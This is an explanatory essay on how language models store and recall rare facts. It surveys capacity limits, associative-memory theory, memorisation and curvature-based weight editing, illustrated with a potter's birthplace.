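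Allen-Zhu and Li chose each birth city from a list of 200. A model that has learned nothing about a person gives the right city a probability of 1/200. If it instead gives the right city a probability of *P*, it has learned log₂(200*P*) bits, which is 7.6 bits when *P* is 1 and 6.6 bits when *P* is ½. They added up the bits for names and attributes in a similar way and divided the total by the number of parameters.

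All the facts about one of these people, excluding the name, total 47.6 bits, so 50 bits is a high estimate for a single fact. Even identifying one town among a million equally likely ones would take only 20 bits. A lower estimate would mean even more facts per neuron.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Their depth and width made little difference. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call facts with 100 exposures rare, but Ilse Varnholt's birthplace has only three.

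Capacity fell much further when the training text contained many other rarely seen facts. In one experiment, an eighth of the text described the people in the test, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, about whom the model learned almost nothing. Capacity for the tested facts, at 100 exposures each, fell by up to a factor of 20. But when the other seven-eighths repeated the biographies of 1,000 people, capacity didn't fall at all.

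Later estimates of capacity are of the same order of magnitude. Li cites Morris and colleagues (2025), who measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models, and Lu and colleagues (2024), who estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The table applies the different capacities to Qwen2.5-7B, again assuming 50 bits per fact.

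| Source of the capacity figure | Bits per parameter | Facts in Qwen2.5-7B | Facts per MLP neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 547 million | About 1,030 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 304 million | About 570 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 152 million | About 290 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures among many other facts | 0.05 | 7.6 million | About 14 |

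These are upper limits from experiments on artificial data, and a real model also needs its parameters for grammar, reasoning and other tasks. For facts seen only three times in training, the limit may be so low that the model stores hardly any of them. If the model doesn't store Varnholt's birthplace, it has no neuron for that fact.

Reserving a neuron for one fact, such as the link between Varnholt and Husum, would also waste most of its capacity. A neuron in Qwen has three vectors of 3,584 numbers each, two that detect patterns and one that it adds to the residual stream. At 2 bits per parameter, those 10,752 numbers could hold about 430 facts.

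A fact may not need an MLP neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer from some of their models and still measured about 2 bits per remaining parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity per parameter by more than a third. They also mention, without giving numbers, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. This could be because each fact depended on several layers, or because the last layer helped make facts stored elsewhere readable.

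### How one matrix can hold many facts

The simplest mathematical model of shared storage is a linear associative memory, which stores all its facts in a single matrix. Each fact links an input vector *e*, such as the model's representation of Dante, to an output vector *u*, such as its representation of Florence. Suppose all these vectors have length 1. The matrix *ue*ᵀ, called an outer product, turns *e* into *u*, because (*ue*ᵀ)*e* = *u*(*e*·*e*) = *u*. To store several facts, the memory adds up their outer products, each with a strength *q*:

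*W* = *q*₁*u*₁*e*₁ᵀ + *q*₂*u*₂*e*₂ᵀ + *q*₃*u*₃*e*₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying *W* by the first input gives

*We*₁ = *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂(*e*₂·*e*₁)*u*₂ + *q*₃(*e*₃·*e*₁)*u*₃ + …

The first term is the signal, and the others are interference from facts whose inputs overlap with this one's. The memory returns the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

Suppose *W* contains three birthplaces. The links from Dante to Florence and from Kafka to Prague have a strength of 1 because the training data repeated them often. The link from Varnholt to Husum has a strength of only 0.05. The vectors for the three towns are at right angles to each other, but the vectors *e* for the three people overlap slightly. Their dot product is 0.1 for Dante and Kafka, 0.1 for Dante and Varnholt, and 0.2 for Kafka and Varnholt.

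| Input | Score for Florence | Score for Prague | Score for Husum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Kafka | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Varnholt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The memory returns the correct answers for Dante and Kafka but returns Prague as Varnholt's birthplace. The matrix contains Varnholt's link to Husum, but Kafka's much stronger link to Prague outweighs it. Varnholt's link hardly affects the answers for the other two.

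The memory could return Varnholt's birthplace correctly without any weights dedicated to her. Either raising the strength of her link to 0.25 or reducing her overlap with the other two people to below 0.05 would be enough. In both cases, every number in *W* would still be a sum of contributions from all three facts. Varnholt has her own input direction and her birthplace has its own term in the sum, so the fact could have its own direction even though it shares every weight.

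A nonlinear MLP can reduce the interference further. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct an MLP in which each neuron multiplies two random measurements of the input. Each neuron's output vector is a sum over all the stored facts, so every neuron contributes to every fact. Together, the neurons approximate a memory that squares the overlaps between inputs. In the example, Varnholt's overlap of 0.2 with Kafka becomes 0.04 and her overlap of 0.1 with Dante becomes 0.01, so Husum, still at 0.05, now has the highest score.

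It scores only 0.01 higher, though, which may not be enough. Garcia and colleagues trained an attention layer to pick out a name from surrounding filler, then added an MLP trained separately to store facts. Given exact inputs, the MLP recalled every fact once each correct answer scored even slightly above the alternatives. The combined model needed a larger margin because attention passed on an imprecise version of the name. A small margin could therefore cause the kind of failure Calderon and colleagues describe, where a fact is in the weights but a question doesn't retrieve it.

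### How many facts can share a layer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many facts such memories can hold. They showed that a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can store about *d*² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the input and output vectors are random and every input has a different answer. It could store only *d* facts if the inputs all had to be at right angles to each other.

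An MLP with *m* neurons has a capacity of about *m* times *d*, again ignoring logarithmic factors, which is much larger than its number of neurons. In the proof's construction, each neuron's output vector again combines the answers to all the facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained small memories of both kinds, the number of links the memories could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicted. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store the facts in either its attention weights or its MLP, if that part has enough parameters.

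Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the exact storage limit for very large matrices. They compared the right answer's score with the scores of all the wrong answers. With *p* facts, the highest-scoring wrong answer usually scores about √(2 ln *p*) times the typical interference.

If the memory simply adds up outer products of equal strength, the right answers score *d*/√*p* on average. But their scores also vary, and the unluckiest of *p* right answers falls about √(2 ln *p*) below the average. To recall every fact, the average must therefore be at least twice √(2 ln *p*), which gives a limit of

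*p* ln *p* = *d*²/8

The best possible matrix instead gives all the right answers nearly the same score, just above the highest wrong one. The average then has to reach only √(2 ln *p*), and the limit becomes

*p* ln *p* = *d*²/2

Giorlandino and colleagues derived this second limit using a simplified version of the problem, in which each input has its own set of competing answers. Barnfield and colleagues (2026) proved it for the original version.

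With *d* = 3,584, the width of Qwen's residual stream, the simple sum can store about 136,000 facts and the best matrix about 490,000. If each input needed its own direction at right angles to the others, the limit would be 3,584 facts. The best matrix stores about 0.7 bits per parameter, roughly a third of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured in trained transformers. But it uses fixed random vectors, whereas a transformer can also learn better representations of its inputs.

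Garcia and colleagues show that their MLP with *W* parameters stores a number of facts proportional to *W*/log *W*, which is within a constant factor of the theoretical maximum. They add that capacity would grow more slowly if each fact were stored in its own neuron. They also analyze inputs that aren't spread out randomly. When similar inputs cluster together, as they do in real language models, interference increases and a layer of a given size can store fewer facts. Varnholt's birthplace would then be harder to store if the model had to distinguish her from many other potters with similar representations.

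*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses an MLP with three dedicated neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer. One gives the answer when the input contains the subject and a relation, another gives the relation, and the third gives the subject. Varnholt and Husum would have their own three neurons, and the MLP could recall either name from the other. For 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, it needs 3 million neurons. With ten relations, these would store 10,000 facts, or one for every 300 neurons. Huang and colleagues chose this design because it was easier to analyse, and they note that a design with shared neurons would use far fewer parameters.

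None of these capacity results distinguishes common facts from rare ones. The constructions by Nichani and Garcia and their colleagues give every fact equal strength, and the exact limit applies to a memory that recalls all its facts correctly. The results show that a layer can hold many more facts than it has neurons, but not which facts a trained model would keep if it couldn't hold them all.

### When some facts are much more common than others

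Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, studied the same kind of matrix with unequal frequencies. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they found that the memory loses a fact of strength *q* when

*dq*² < *Q*

Here *Q* is the largest sum of squared strengths for any group of facts with the same answer. Whether a fact survives therefore depends on how strong the competing facts are, as it did for Varnholt.

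They compared three ways of setting the strengths. Suppose the fact at rank *r* occurs 1/*r*² times as often as the most common one, and *d* is 10,000. (This is a steeper decline than in the earlier example.) Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the results are as follows:

- If each fact's strength is proportional to its frequency, the memory keeps about *d*^(1/4) facts. That is only the ten most common ones.
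- If all facts have the same strength and there are many more than *d* of them, the interference overwhelms nearly everything.
- If the memory stores only the most common facts, all with the same strength, and leaves out the rest, it keeps about *d*, or 10,000.

The third approach gives the lowest possible error rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In this model, then, the best way to store a rare fact is in the same matrix and with the same strength as a common one. If there isn't enough room, it is best to leave the rare fact out completely so that it doesn't interfere with the others. The model has only one matrix, so it couldn't store rare facts separately.

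The capacity here is about *d* rather than *d*² because many inputs share an answer. In most of their simulations, Cabannes and colleagues used 100 inputs and five possible answers. If many people were born in Florence, interference from all of them adds up on that answer. Real facts fall between this case and one where each input has its own answer. CounterFact, for instance, has far more subjects than objects. A rare fact with an unusual answer, such as Husum, may therefore compete with answers that are correct for hundreds of other people.

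Training doesn't make strength exactly proportional to frequency. Each update is proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability that the memory already gives to the right answer, so well-known facts soon stop getting stronger. For a memory with plenty of space, Cabannes and colleagues approximate the effect of one exposure as

new *q* = *q* + *γ* / (1 + e^*q*/*M*)

where *γ* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and *M* is the number of possible answers. Take *M* = 1,000. With *γ* = 1, three exposures give a strength of about 3 and a thousand exposures give about 13.8. The common fact has had 333 times as many exposures but is less than five times as strong. With *γ* = 0.001, neither fact gets close to the point where updates shrink. Their strengths are about 0.003 and 1, almost the same ratio as their exposures.

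This may help explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeating the biographies of 1,000 people did no harm. Once a model knows those biographies, they cause only small updates, and facts about 1,000 people take up little space. The biographies of the other 100 million people kept causing large updates because the model never learned them.

When space was limited, however, a high learning rate in simulations by Cabannes and colleagues stored rare links quickly but often damaged existing ones. A low rate protected the older links but never stored the rare ones. Processing many examples at once, in large batches, made link strengths follow frequency more closely. Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the updates, made them more even. Language models generally train with both large batches and a method like Adam, so it's hard to predict from this theory how strongly they would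 store a fact that appears three times in training.

Cabannes and colleagues also show how a model could avoid the limit by learning the input vectors. If the vector for Dante already points toward Florence, the matrix doesn't have to store the link. With learned vectors, a memory with just two dimensions correctly linked 100 inputs to five answers. But one vector can't point toward every fact about Dante at once. They consider this solution unrealistic when different parts of a network need different links from the same vector.

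### Athletes and their sports

In the series of posts *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, to see how a real model handles shared storage. This simple task suits the purpose because a name usually gives no clue to the sport, so the model has to combine a first name and a surname, each shared by many people, and look up what it has learned about that person.

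They could explain the overall route, which closely matches the one Geva and colleagues found for other facts. Early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, and a series of MLP layers then turns the result into a representation of the sport.

They also isolated the part that does the lookup, which is five MLP layers from the trained model without the attention between them. Given the combined representation of an athlete's name, these layers alone identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

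The researchers could not explain how the neurons in those five layers look up an athlete's sport. The evidence went against the purest version of one simple hypothesis, that single neurons each recognise a combination of first name and surname and directly add the sport, because the layers also depend on one another's output. They found no simple alternative that explained the whole lookup and describe the ambitious version of the project as mostly a failure.

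This is some evidence against dedicated neurons. If each athlete had one, the researchers should have had a much easier task, since they had narrowed the search to five layers and could examine every neuron in them. Those layers contain about 51,000 neurons, enough for one per athlete if the neurons had no other function. But failing to find a simple explanation doesn't prove that the facts share storage as they do in the matrix *W*. The study also tested athletes whose sport the model could recall, not rare facts, and choosing among a few sports is much easier than recalling a small town.

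Such a lookup may be hard to understand because the facts are arbitrary. A calculation has intermediate results that a researcher can recognise, such as a carried digit in addition. But a model doesn't need to work out anything else from an athlete's name before giving the sport, so the activations between the first layer and the fifth may have no meaning of their own.

### When a concept gets its own dimension

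Sharing isn't always the best solution. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of concepts into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, and some concepts got a dimension to themselves. The training loss was the squared error on each concept, weighted by its importance.

A simplified version with two concepts and one dimension makes it possible to calculate which arrangement is best. Suppose concept A is present with probability *p*ₐ and has importance *I*ₐ, and concept B independently has probability *p*_b and importance *I*_b. Each has a strength of 1 when present. The network can give the whole dimension to A and ignore B, which causes an error whenever B is present:

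loss without sharing = *I*_b *p*_b

Or it can represent A as +1 and B as −1 on the same line. It then reconstructs either one perfectly when it occurs alone, but loses both when they occur together:

loss with sharing = (*I*ₐ + *I*_b) *p*ₐ *p*_b

Sharing is better if (*I*ₐ + *I*_b)*p*ₐ is less than *I*_b. If A and B are equally important, A must be present less than half of the time. If A is nine times as important as B, it must be present less than a tenth of the time.

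Making B rarer reduces the benefit of representing it and the number of collisions with A by the same proportion, so B's frequency doesn't affect whether the two should share a dimension. A gets its own dimension by being common or important. Almost any single fact is irrelevant to almost any given text, so by this reasoning even Dante's birthplace would usually share a dimension.

Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed the frequency of one concept in the pentagon described earlier. The other four moved away from it as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

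These experiments support dedicated dimensions for common concepts, but a related experiment better supports them for rare facts. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of examples of various sizes instead of an endless supply of new ones. Each example was a random combination of a few concepts out of thousands. With few examples, the network gave each one its own direction, with the directions evenly spaced around a circle, and didn't represent the underlying concepts in any orderly way. With many examples, it represented the concepts instead. With an intermediate number, it did especially badly on examples it hadn't seen.

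A rare fact resembles one of those memorised examples. No general pattern would let a model infer that Varnholt was born in Husum, so it has to memorise the link. But the small networks were trained on each example many times, while Varnholt's birthplace appears only three times among the trillions of tokens a language model is trained on. Having its own direction also didn't give an example its own unit. The network had only two dimensions, so with more than two examples, the directions had to overlap.

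## Are rarely seen facts memorised differently from common ones?

A model has to memorise both Dante's birthplace and Varnholt's, but researchers use "memorise" in at least three ways. A classifier memorises a training example if it gets the label right only because it saw that example. A language model memorises a passage verbatim if it can reproduce it word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses "factual memorisation" to mean that a model learns what a document states and can express it in different words. It adds that models very often learn facts this way without memorising the document. Memorising Varnholt's birthplace is the third kind, but much of the evidence about where models keep memorised material concerns the other two.

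### Why learn something seen only once?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why successful classifiers memorise even odd and mislabelled training examples. One might expect a model to do better on new data if it ignored them. Suppose the training set has *n* examples. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each class contains many subgroups. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles.
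2. The frequencies of these subgroups have a long tail, so many subgroups have just one example in the training set.
3. The model can't label a subgroup reliably until it has seen a member of it.
4. If a subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of all data, memorising its one example raises accuracy on new data by about 1/*n*. If the subgroup is far rarer than that, memorising the example gains almost nothing.
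5. A single example doesn't reveal which kind of subgroup it came from, so the model has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the first.

Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups that follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subgroup. Failing to fit one of them lowers accuracy by at least 0.47/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of training examples. That is about half the loss for a subgroup that makes up exactly 1/*n* of the data. With ten classes, a model that fits none of them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible error rate of about 15%.

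The theory is about labels, so applying it to facts requires an extra step. Varnholt's birthplace would be the label, and all the future text that depends on it would be the subgroup. A single training example linking her to Husum doesn't show whether the link will ever matter again, so by Feldman's reasoning a model should learn it in case it does. But the argument doesn't account for limited storage. In the matrix that Cabannes and colleagues studied, the best policy was to leave rare facts out when there wasn't enough room.

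Feldman measures how far a model has memorised an example by comparing models trained with and without it:

memorisation = *P*(correct, trained with the example) − *P*(correct, trained without it)

If only one page mentioned Varnholt's birthplace, deleting that page would probably leave the model unable to answer, and the score would be high. Deleting one of the thousands of pages about Dante would change nothing, and the score would be near zero. The measure would therefore separate the two facts even if the model stored them in the same way. Feldman's theory explains what a model has to learn, and it would hold whether the model stored a fact in a shared matrix or a dedicated neuron.

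Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each model saw a random 70% of the images, because retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. They then gave each image a memorisation score by comparing the models that had seen it with those that hadn't. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Leaving all of these out of training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set.

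They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image made a large difference to one test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those images were strongly affected by only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, as the theory predicts if both come from the same rare subgroup.

One of their experiments gives evidence about where memorisation happens. On a smaller image dataset, they trained a full network once, then retrained only its last layer on different subsets of the images, keeping the other layers fixed. This method completely failed to detect memorised examples. The fixed layers had already been trained on every image, so most of the memorisation had evidently happened there.

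*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that any sufficiently accurate model must memorise examples that are the only ones of their kind, though it is unclear how far this applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

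### What a single exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and resumed training on the original data, adding passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. The repeated passages were identical in some runs and paraphrased in others.

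The researchers tracked the probability of a key phrase in a sentence copied from the passage, which tests verbatim memory, and in a reworded version, which comes closer to testing factual recall. In both, the phrase's log-probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. If another exposure came soon enough, the next jump started from a higher level.

A jump in log-probability doesn't always change the model's answer. Suppose the model gives "Husum" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as Varnholt's birthplace, and one exposure raises its log-probability by 2. The probability increases about sevenfold, but only to 1 in 14,000, so the model would still name another town. It would need several such gains before it got the answer right.

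Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The model lost about as much of its gain between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure as between 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the line they fitted is logarithmic. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even when the model was tested on the reworded sentences, but it also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the gains were similar. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on the reworded sentences as on the copied ones.

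Chang and colleagues suggest that this creates a "learnability threshold". If exposures are so far apart that each gain disappears before the next one, the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. The threshold depends on how the model is trained. When they cut the number of text sequences in each training step from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the estimated time to complete forgetting, measured in tokens, was dozens of times shorter.

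The threshold is an extrapolation, however. The experiments covered about 2,000 steps, while OLMo-7B takes about 400,000 steps to train on 1.7 trillion tokens. If Varnholt's three pages were evenly spread through that text, they would be more than 130,000 steps apart. The experiments were too short to show whether any trace of a single exposure survives that long.

On this account, models memorise common and rare facts by the same process, and the facts differ only in how many exposures they get and how far apart those exposures are. An exposure to a new fact changes the model's predictions at least as much as an exposure to a familiar one, since the first exposure to a passage produced the largest jump. But the experiment measured the model's predictions rather than its weights, so the same rise and fall could occur whether the facts about Varnholt were in a shared store or in neurons dedicated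 to her.

### Learning and forgetting by frequency

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, studied real facts instead of invented ones. They labelled the mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. This let them look up which training steps contained a passage mentioning both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question. They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had gained or lost since the previous test.

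The model both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones. It still learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 training passages between tests, and it forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

This doesn't mean that common facts are more fragile, because a model can forget only what it has learned, and it has learned far more of the common facts. If it knows 600 of 1,000 common facts and 50 of 1,000 rare ones, and forgets 10% of what it knows in each group, it loses 6% of all the common facts and only 0.5% of the rare ones. Also, a fact counted as learned if the model correctly answered a single question about it, so a lucky guess at one test followed by a wrong answer at the next would look like learning and forgetting.

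Frequency only partly explains which facts the model learned. The best period for learning differed between relations, for example between a place's country and a person's religion. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, those the model got right were more likely to have appeared with both names written out. For the rarest facts, the passages always gave both names, whether or not the model had learned the fact.

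"Rare" also means something different in a corpus this small. The Wikipedia text had 3.6 billion tokens, so a fact that appeared in it once was as frequent as one that appears about 280 times in a trillion tokens. Varnholt's birthplace appears three times in several trillion tokens, so the finding that models can learn rare facts may not extend to facts as rare as hers.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested how easily the model's facts could be overridden. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked the model to complete the same sentence. It was more likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in training, and also when its answers had switched between right and wrong during training. Rare facts thus seem to leave weaker associations, even among facts that the model had answered correctly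 at some point. Storing rare facts in the same place as common ones, but more weakly, would explain this result, although a dedicated neuron with small weights could be just as easy to override.

Recall also follows frequency closely in a larger model. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,197 facts in 12 languages to test versions of OLMo-7B saved during training. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that named both its subject and its object. After 400,000 training steps, the chance of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of frequency (*r* = 0.93). The relationship was already as strong after 30,000 steps. In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and then hardly improved.

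In English, the frequency that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 documents, and the model recalled only seven facts below it. But the reported accuracy implies that no more than a few dozen of the English facts were that rare, so the test provides little evidence about rare facts in English. In Catalan, the best cut-off was much higher, at 2,506 documents, and the model recalled 384 facts below it. It had mostly learned these from English, where the same facts were common. A fact that is rare in one language can therefore still be easy to recall, which would be hard to explain if the model stored each language's version in its own unit.

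### Rare facts use a route that common facts build

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how models develop the ability to look up facts. They trained small transformers on invented biographies like those used by Allen-Zhu and Li. For each person, they tested the model on sentence patterns it hadn't seen with that person's name, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

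Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stayed flat, at the level possible without information about any individual. Finally, it began to learn who was born where. The length of the flat phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

During the flat phase, the model was learning to direct its attention to the person's name. To check this, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models but replaced their attention patterns with those of a model that had already been through this phase. The new models skipped the flat phase and began learning individual facts much sooner. The model therefore learns how to look up a fact before it learns most of the facts.

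They then made some people more common than others. The person at rank *r* appeared in proportion to 1/*r*^α, so α = 0 made everyone equally common and α = 1 gave Zipf's law. The flat phase was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. After it ended, though, the model learned fastest when everyone was equally common, because the rarest people held back its average performance when frequencies were uneven. Training on a small group first and adding everyone else later worked better than using either equal or uneven frequencies throughout.

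In these models, examples about frequently mentioned people help train the lookup mechanism that the model later uses for everyone. A rarely mentioned person such as Varnholt may need her own entry in the model's memory, but the model can reach it through this shared mechanism. A completely separate system for rare facts is therefore less plausible, because it would have very few examples from which to learn how to look facts up.

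The stored facts were easy to damage. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model only on facts about new people, it lost much of what it had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, and a network with one hidden MLP layer and no attention showed the same behaviour on a simpler task, so the damage probably occurred in the MLP layers.

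If each person had neurons that no other name activated, learning about new people should not have damaged the old facts. The collapse is therefore evidence that facts about different people share weights, at least in a model with 44 million parameters. But the method may exaggerate the collapse. As soon as the model learned facts about some people, it began to give confident, wrong answers about people it had never seen. Correcting these answers requires large updates, which may damage the old facts more than storing the new ones does.

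Mixing old biographies into the new training data reduced the damage and helped the model recover. Ordinary training repeats common facts in a similar way, because pages about Dante appear often. Varnholt's birthplace appears only three times, so the model may be more likely to forget it between exposures. This is an inference from the results, because Zucchet and colleagues didn't compare how much the model forgot about common and rare people.

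### Sharp and flat directions in the weights

Common and rare facts could end up in different parts of the weights even if they are learned through the same training process. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a difference by examining how much the model's predictions worsen when its weights are moved in different directions.

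At the end of training, moving the weights a small distance *ε* in a given direction raises the loss by about ½*hε*², where *h* is the curvature in that direction. A direction is sharp if *h* is large, so that even a small move raises the loss a lot, and flat if *h* is small.

A direction can be sharp for one example but flat on average. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. A direction that helps the model with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every example, so its average is 1. A direction that matters only for a sentence about Varnholt might have a curvature of 50 for that sentence and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.05. Earlier studies linked memorised examples to sharp curvature because they measured it for one example at a time. Merullo and colleagues measured the average, so directions that many examples share look sharp and rarely used ones look flat.

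Computing every curvature exactly is impractical. For a matrix with 10 million weights, the full table would have 100 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature. Let *a* be the vector that enters the matrix and *g* the gradient at its output, which measures how the loss would respond to a change there. A component *uv*ᵀ of the matrix reads from direction *v* and writes to direction *u*, and its curvature is approximately

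mean of (*g*·*u*)²(*a*·*v*)² ≈ mean of (*g*·*u*)² × mean of (*a*·*v*)²

The approximation on the right replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. A component counts as flat if inputs rarely point along *v*, or if changes along *u* rarely affect the loss. Merullo and colleagues estimated both averages from about 20 million tokens of text.

This approximation makes the rarest directions look even flatter than they are. Suppose one token in a million comes from text about Varnholt, and a component matters only for that text, with both squared terms equal to 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The average of their product is one in a million, but the approximation multiplies their separate averages and gives one in a trillion. With only three pages about her among trillions of tokens, Varnholt would be far rarer than one token in a million, and a sample of 20 million tokens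 would almost certainly not mention her.

Merullo and colleagues first compared ordinary text with passages that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model could recite exactly. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the recited passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than the recited passages did.

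They then edited the MLPs in layers 23 to 25. In two of the three matrices in each MLP, they kept the sharpest components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

| Ability | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
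| Recalling facts from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model could recite almost none of the long passages, but it still answered most of the factual questions it had answered before. It can't have been answering those questions by reciting such passages.

But the gap may be weaker evidence about storage than it seems, because the tests differ in length. A fact usually takes a few tokens to state, while completing a famous quotation took eight and reciting a passage took 48 in a row. If each token of a quotation had an 80% chance of surviving the edit, all eight would survive about 17% of the time, close to the observed 16%. Each token of a quotation may therefore have been about as robust as a fact.

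Arithmetic errors are a reason not to treat flat directions as a store of rare facts. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that the model seldom uses for other text. They acknowledge that some flat directions could be part of a sophisticated mechanism rather than a memory.

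The edit also removes a huge number of flat directions at once, so it can't show whether any one of them serves a single fact about Varnholt or facts about a thousand equally obscure people. Keeping only the strongest components of the matrices, without using curvature data, reduced recitation almost as much as the edit did in this model.

### Do rare facts lose more?

Merullo and colleagues used a dataset of 26 relations to test whether frequency affected which facts the model lost. Accuracy hardly changed for the most frequent relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. It fell much more for the least frequent ones, with a relative drop of 78% for companies' chief executives.

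This is the most direct evidence that rarely seen facts rely more on flat directions, but it compares relations rather than individual facts, so it doesn't show whether a model's memory of who runs an obscure company is more vulnerable than its memory of who runs a famous one. The order of the relations also came from a study of an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. It reflected how readily that model formed simple links between subjects and answers, which Merullo and colleagues point out only roughly matches frequency.

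The relations also differ in how easily their answers can be guessed. A model that has lost a specific fact can still guess a country's largest city from its general associations, because most of these cities are famous in their own right. Guessing the name of a chief executive, who may be known for little besides the job, is much harder. This difference could explain part of the losses for rare relations.

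Some difference between common and rare facts is also almost inevitable with this method, because anything that matters to many predictions raises the average curvature of the directions it uses. The edit removes flat directions, so it spares the directions that a rare fact shares with common facts and removes those that common facts don't use. Because this harms rare relations more, it suggests that some of what the model knows about them isn't in the most widely shared directions. That would be a modest difference in storage, since many rare facts could still share the removed directions.

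Rare facts could also differ from common ones only in how strongly the model learned them. This may also explain why recall of rarer facts fell more when Liu, Chen and colleagues switched off relation-specific neurons. If removing flat directions slightly disturbs every answer's score, the model will lose weakly learned facts first, wherever it stores them.

### Memorised images and memorised text

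Better evidence for small, specialised units comes from image classifiers. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that memorisation of an individual example often depends on only a handful of neurons scattered across several layers. Memorisation may therefore be localised to a small set of neurons, but not to a single layer.

Those experiments concern labels, and an image classifier usually sees each training image many times, so we can't conclude from them that Varnholt's birthplace also depends on a handful of neurons. An example can also depend on a few neurons that are used for other things, in which case they would pass the test of necessity but not the test of exclusivity.

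In experiments on image classifiers, Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could only memorise. After they removed the flat directions from the first and last layers, the model reproduced 3.5% of these false labels, down from 82%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of these images, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. A memorised exception can therefore occupy directions that the model doesn't need for its general abilities.

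A rare fact is like such an exception in that nothing else in the training data predicts it. But a model that loses a false label can infer the correct one from similar images. If a model lost the link between Varnholt and Husum, its general knowledge might still lead it to a German town, but it could not infer the right one.

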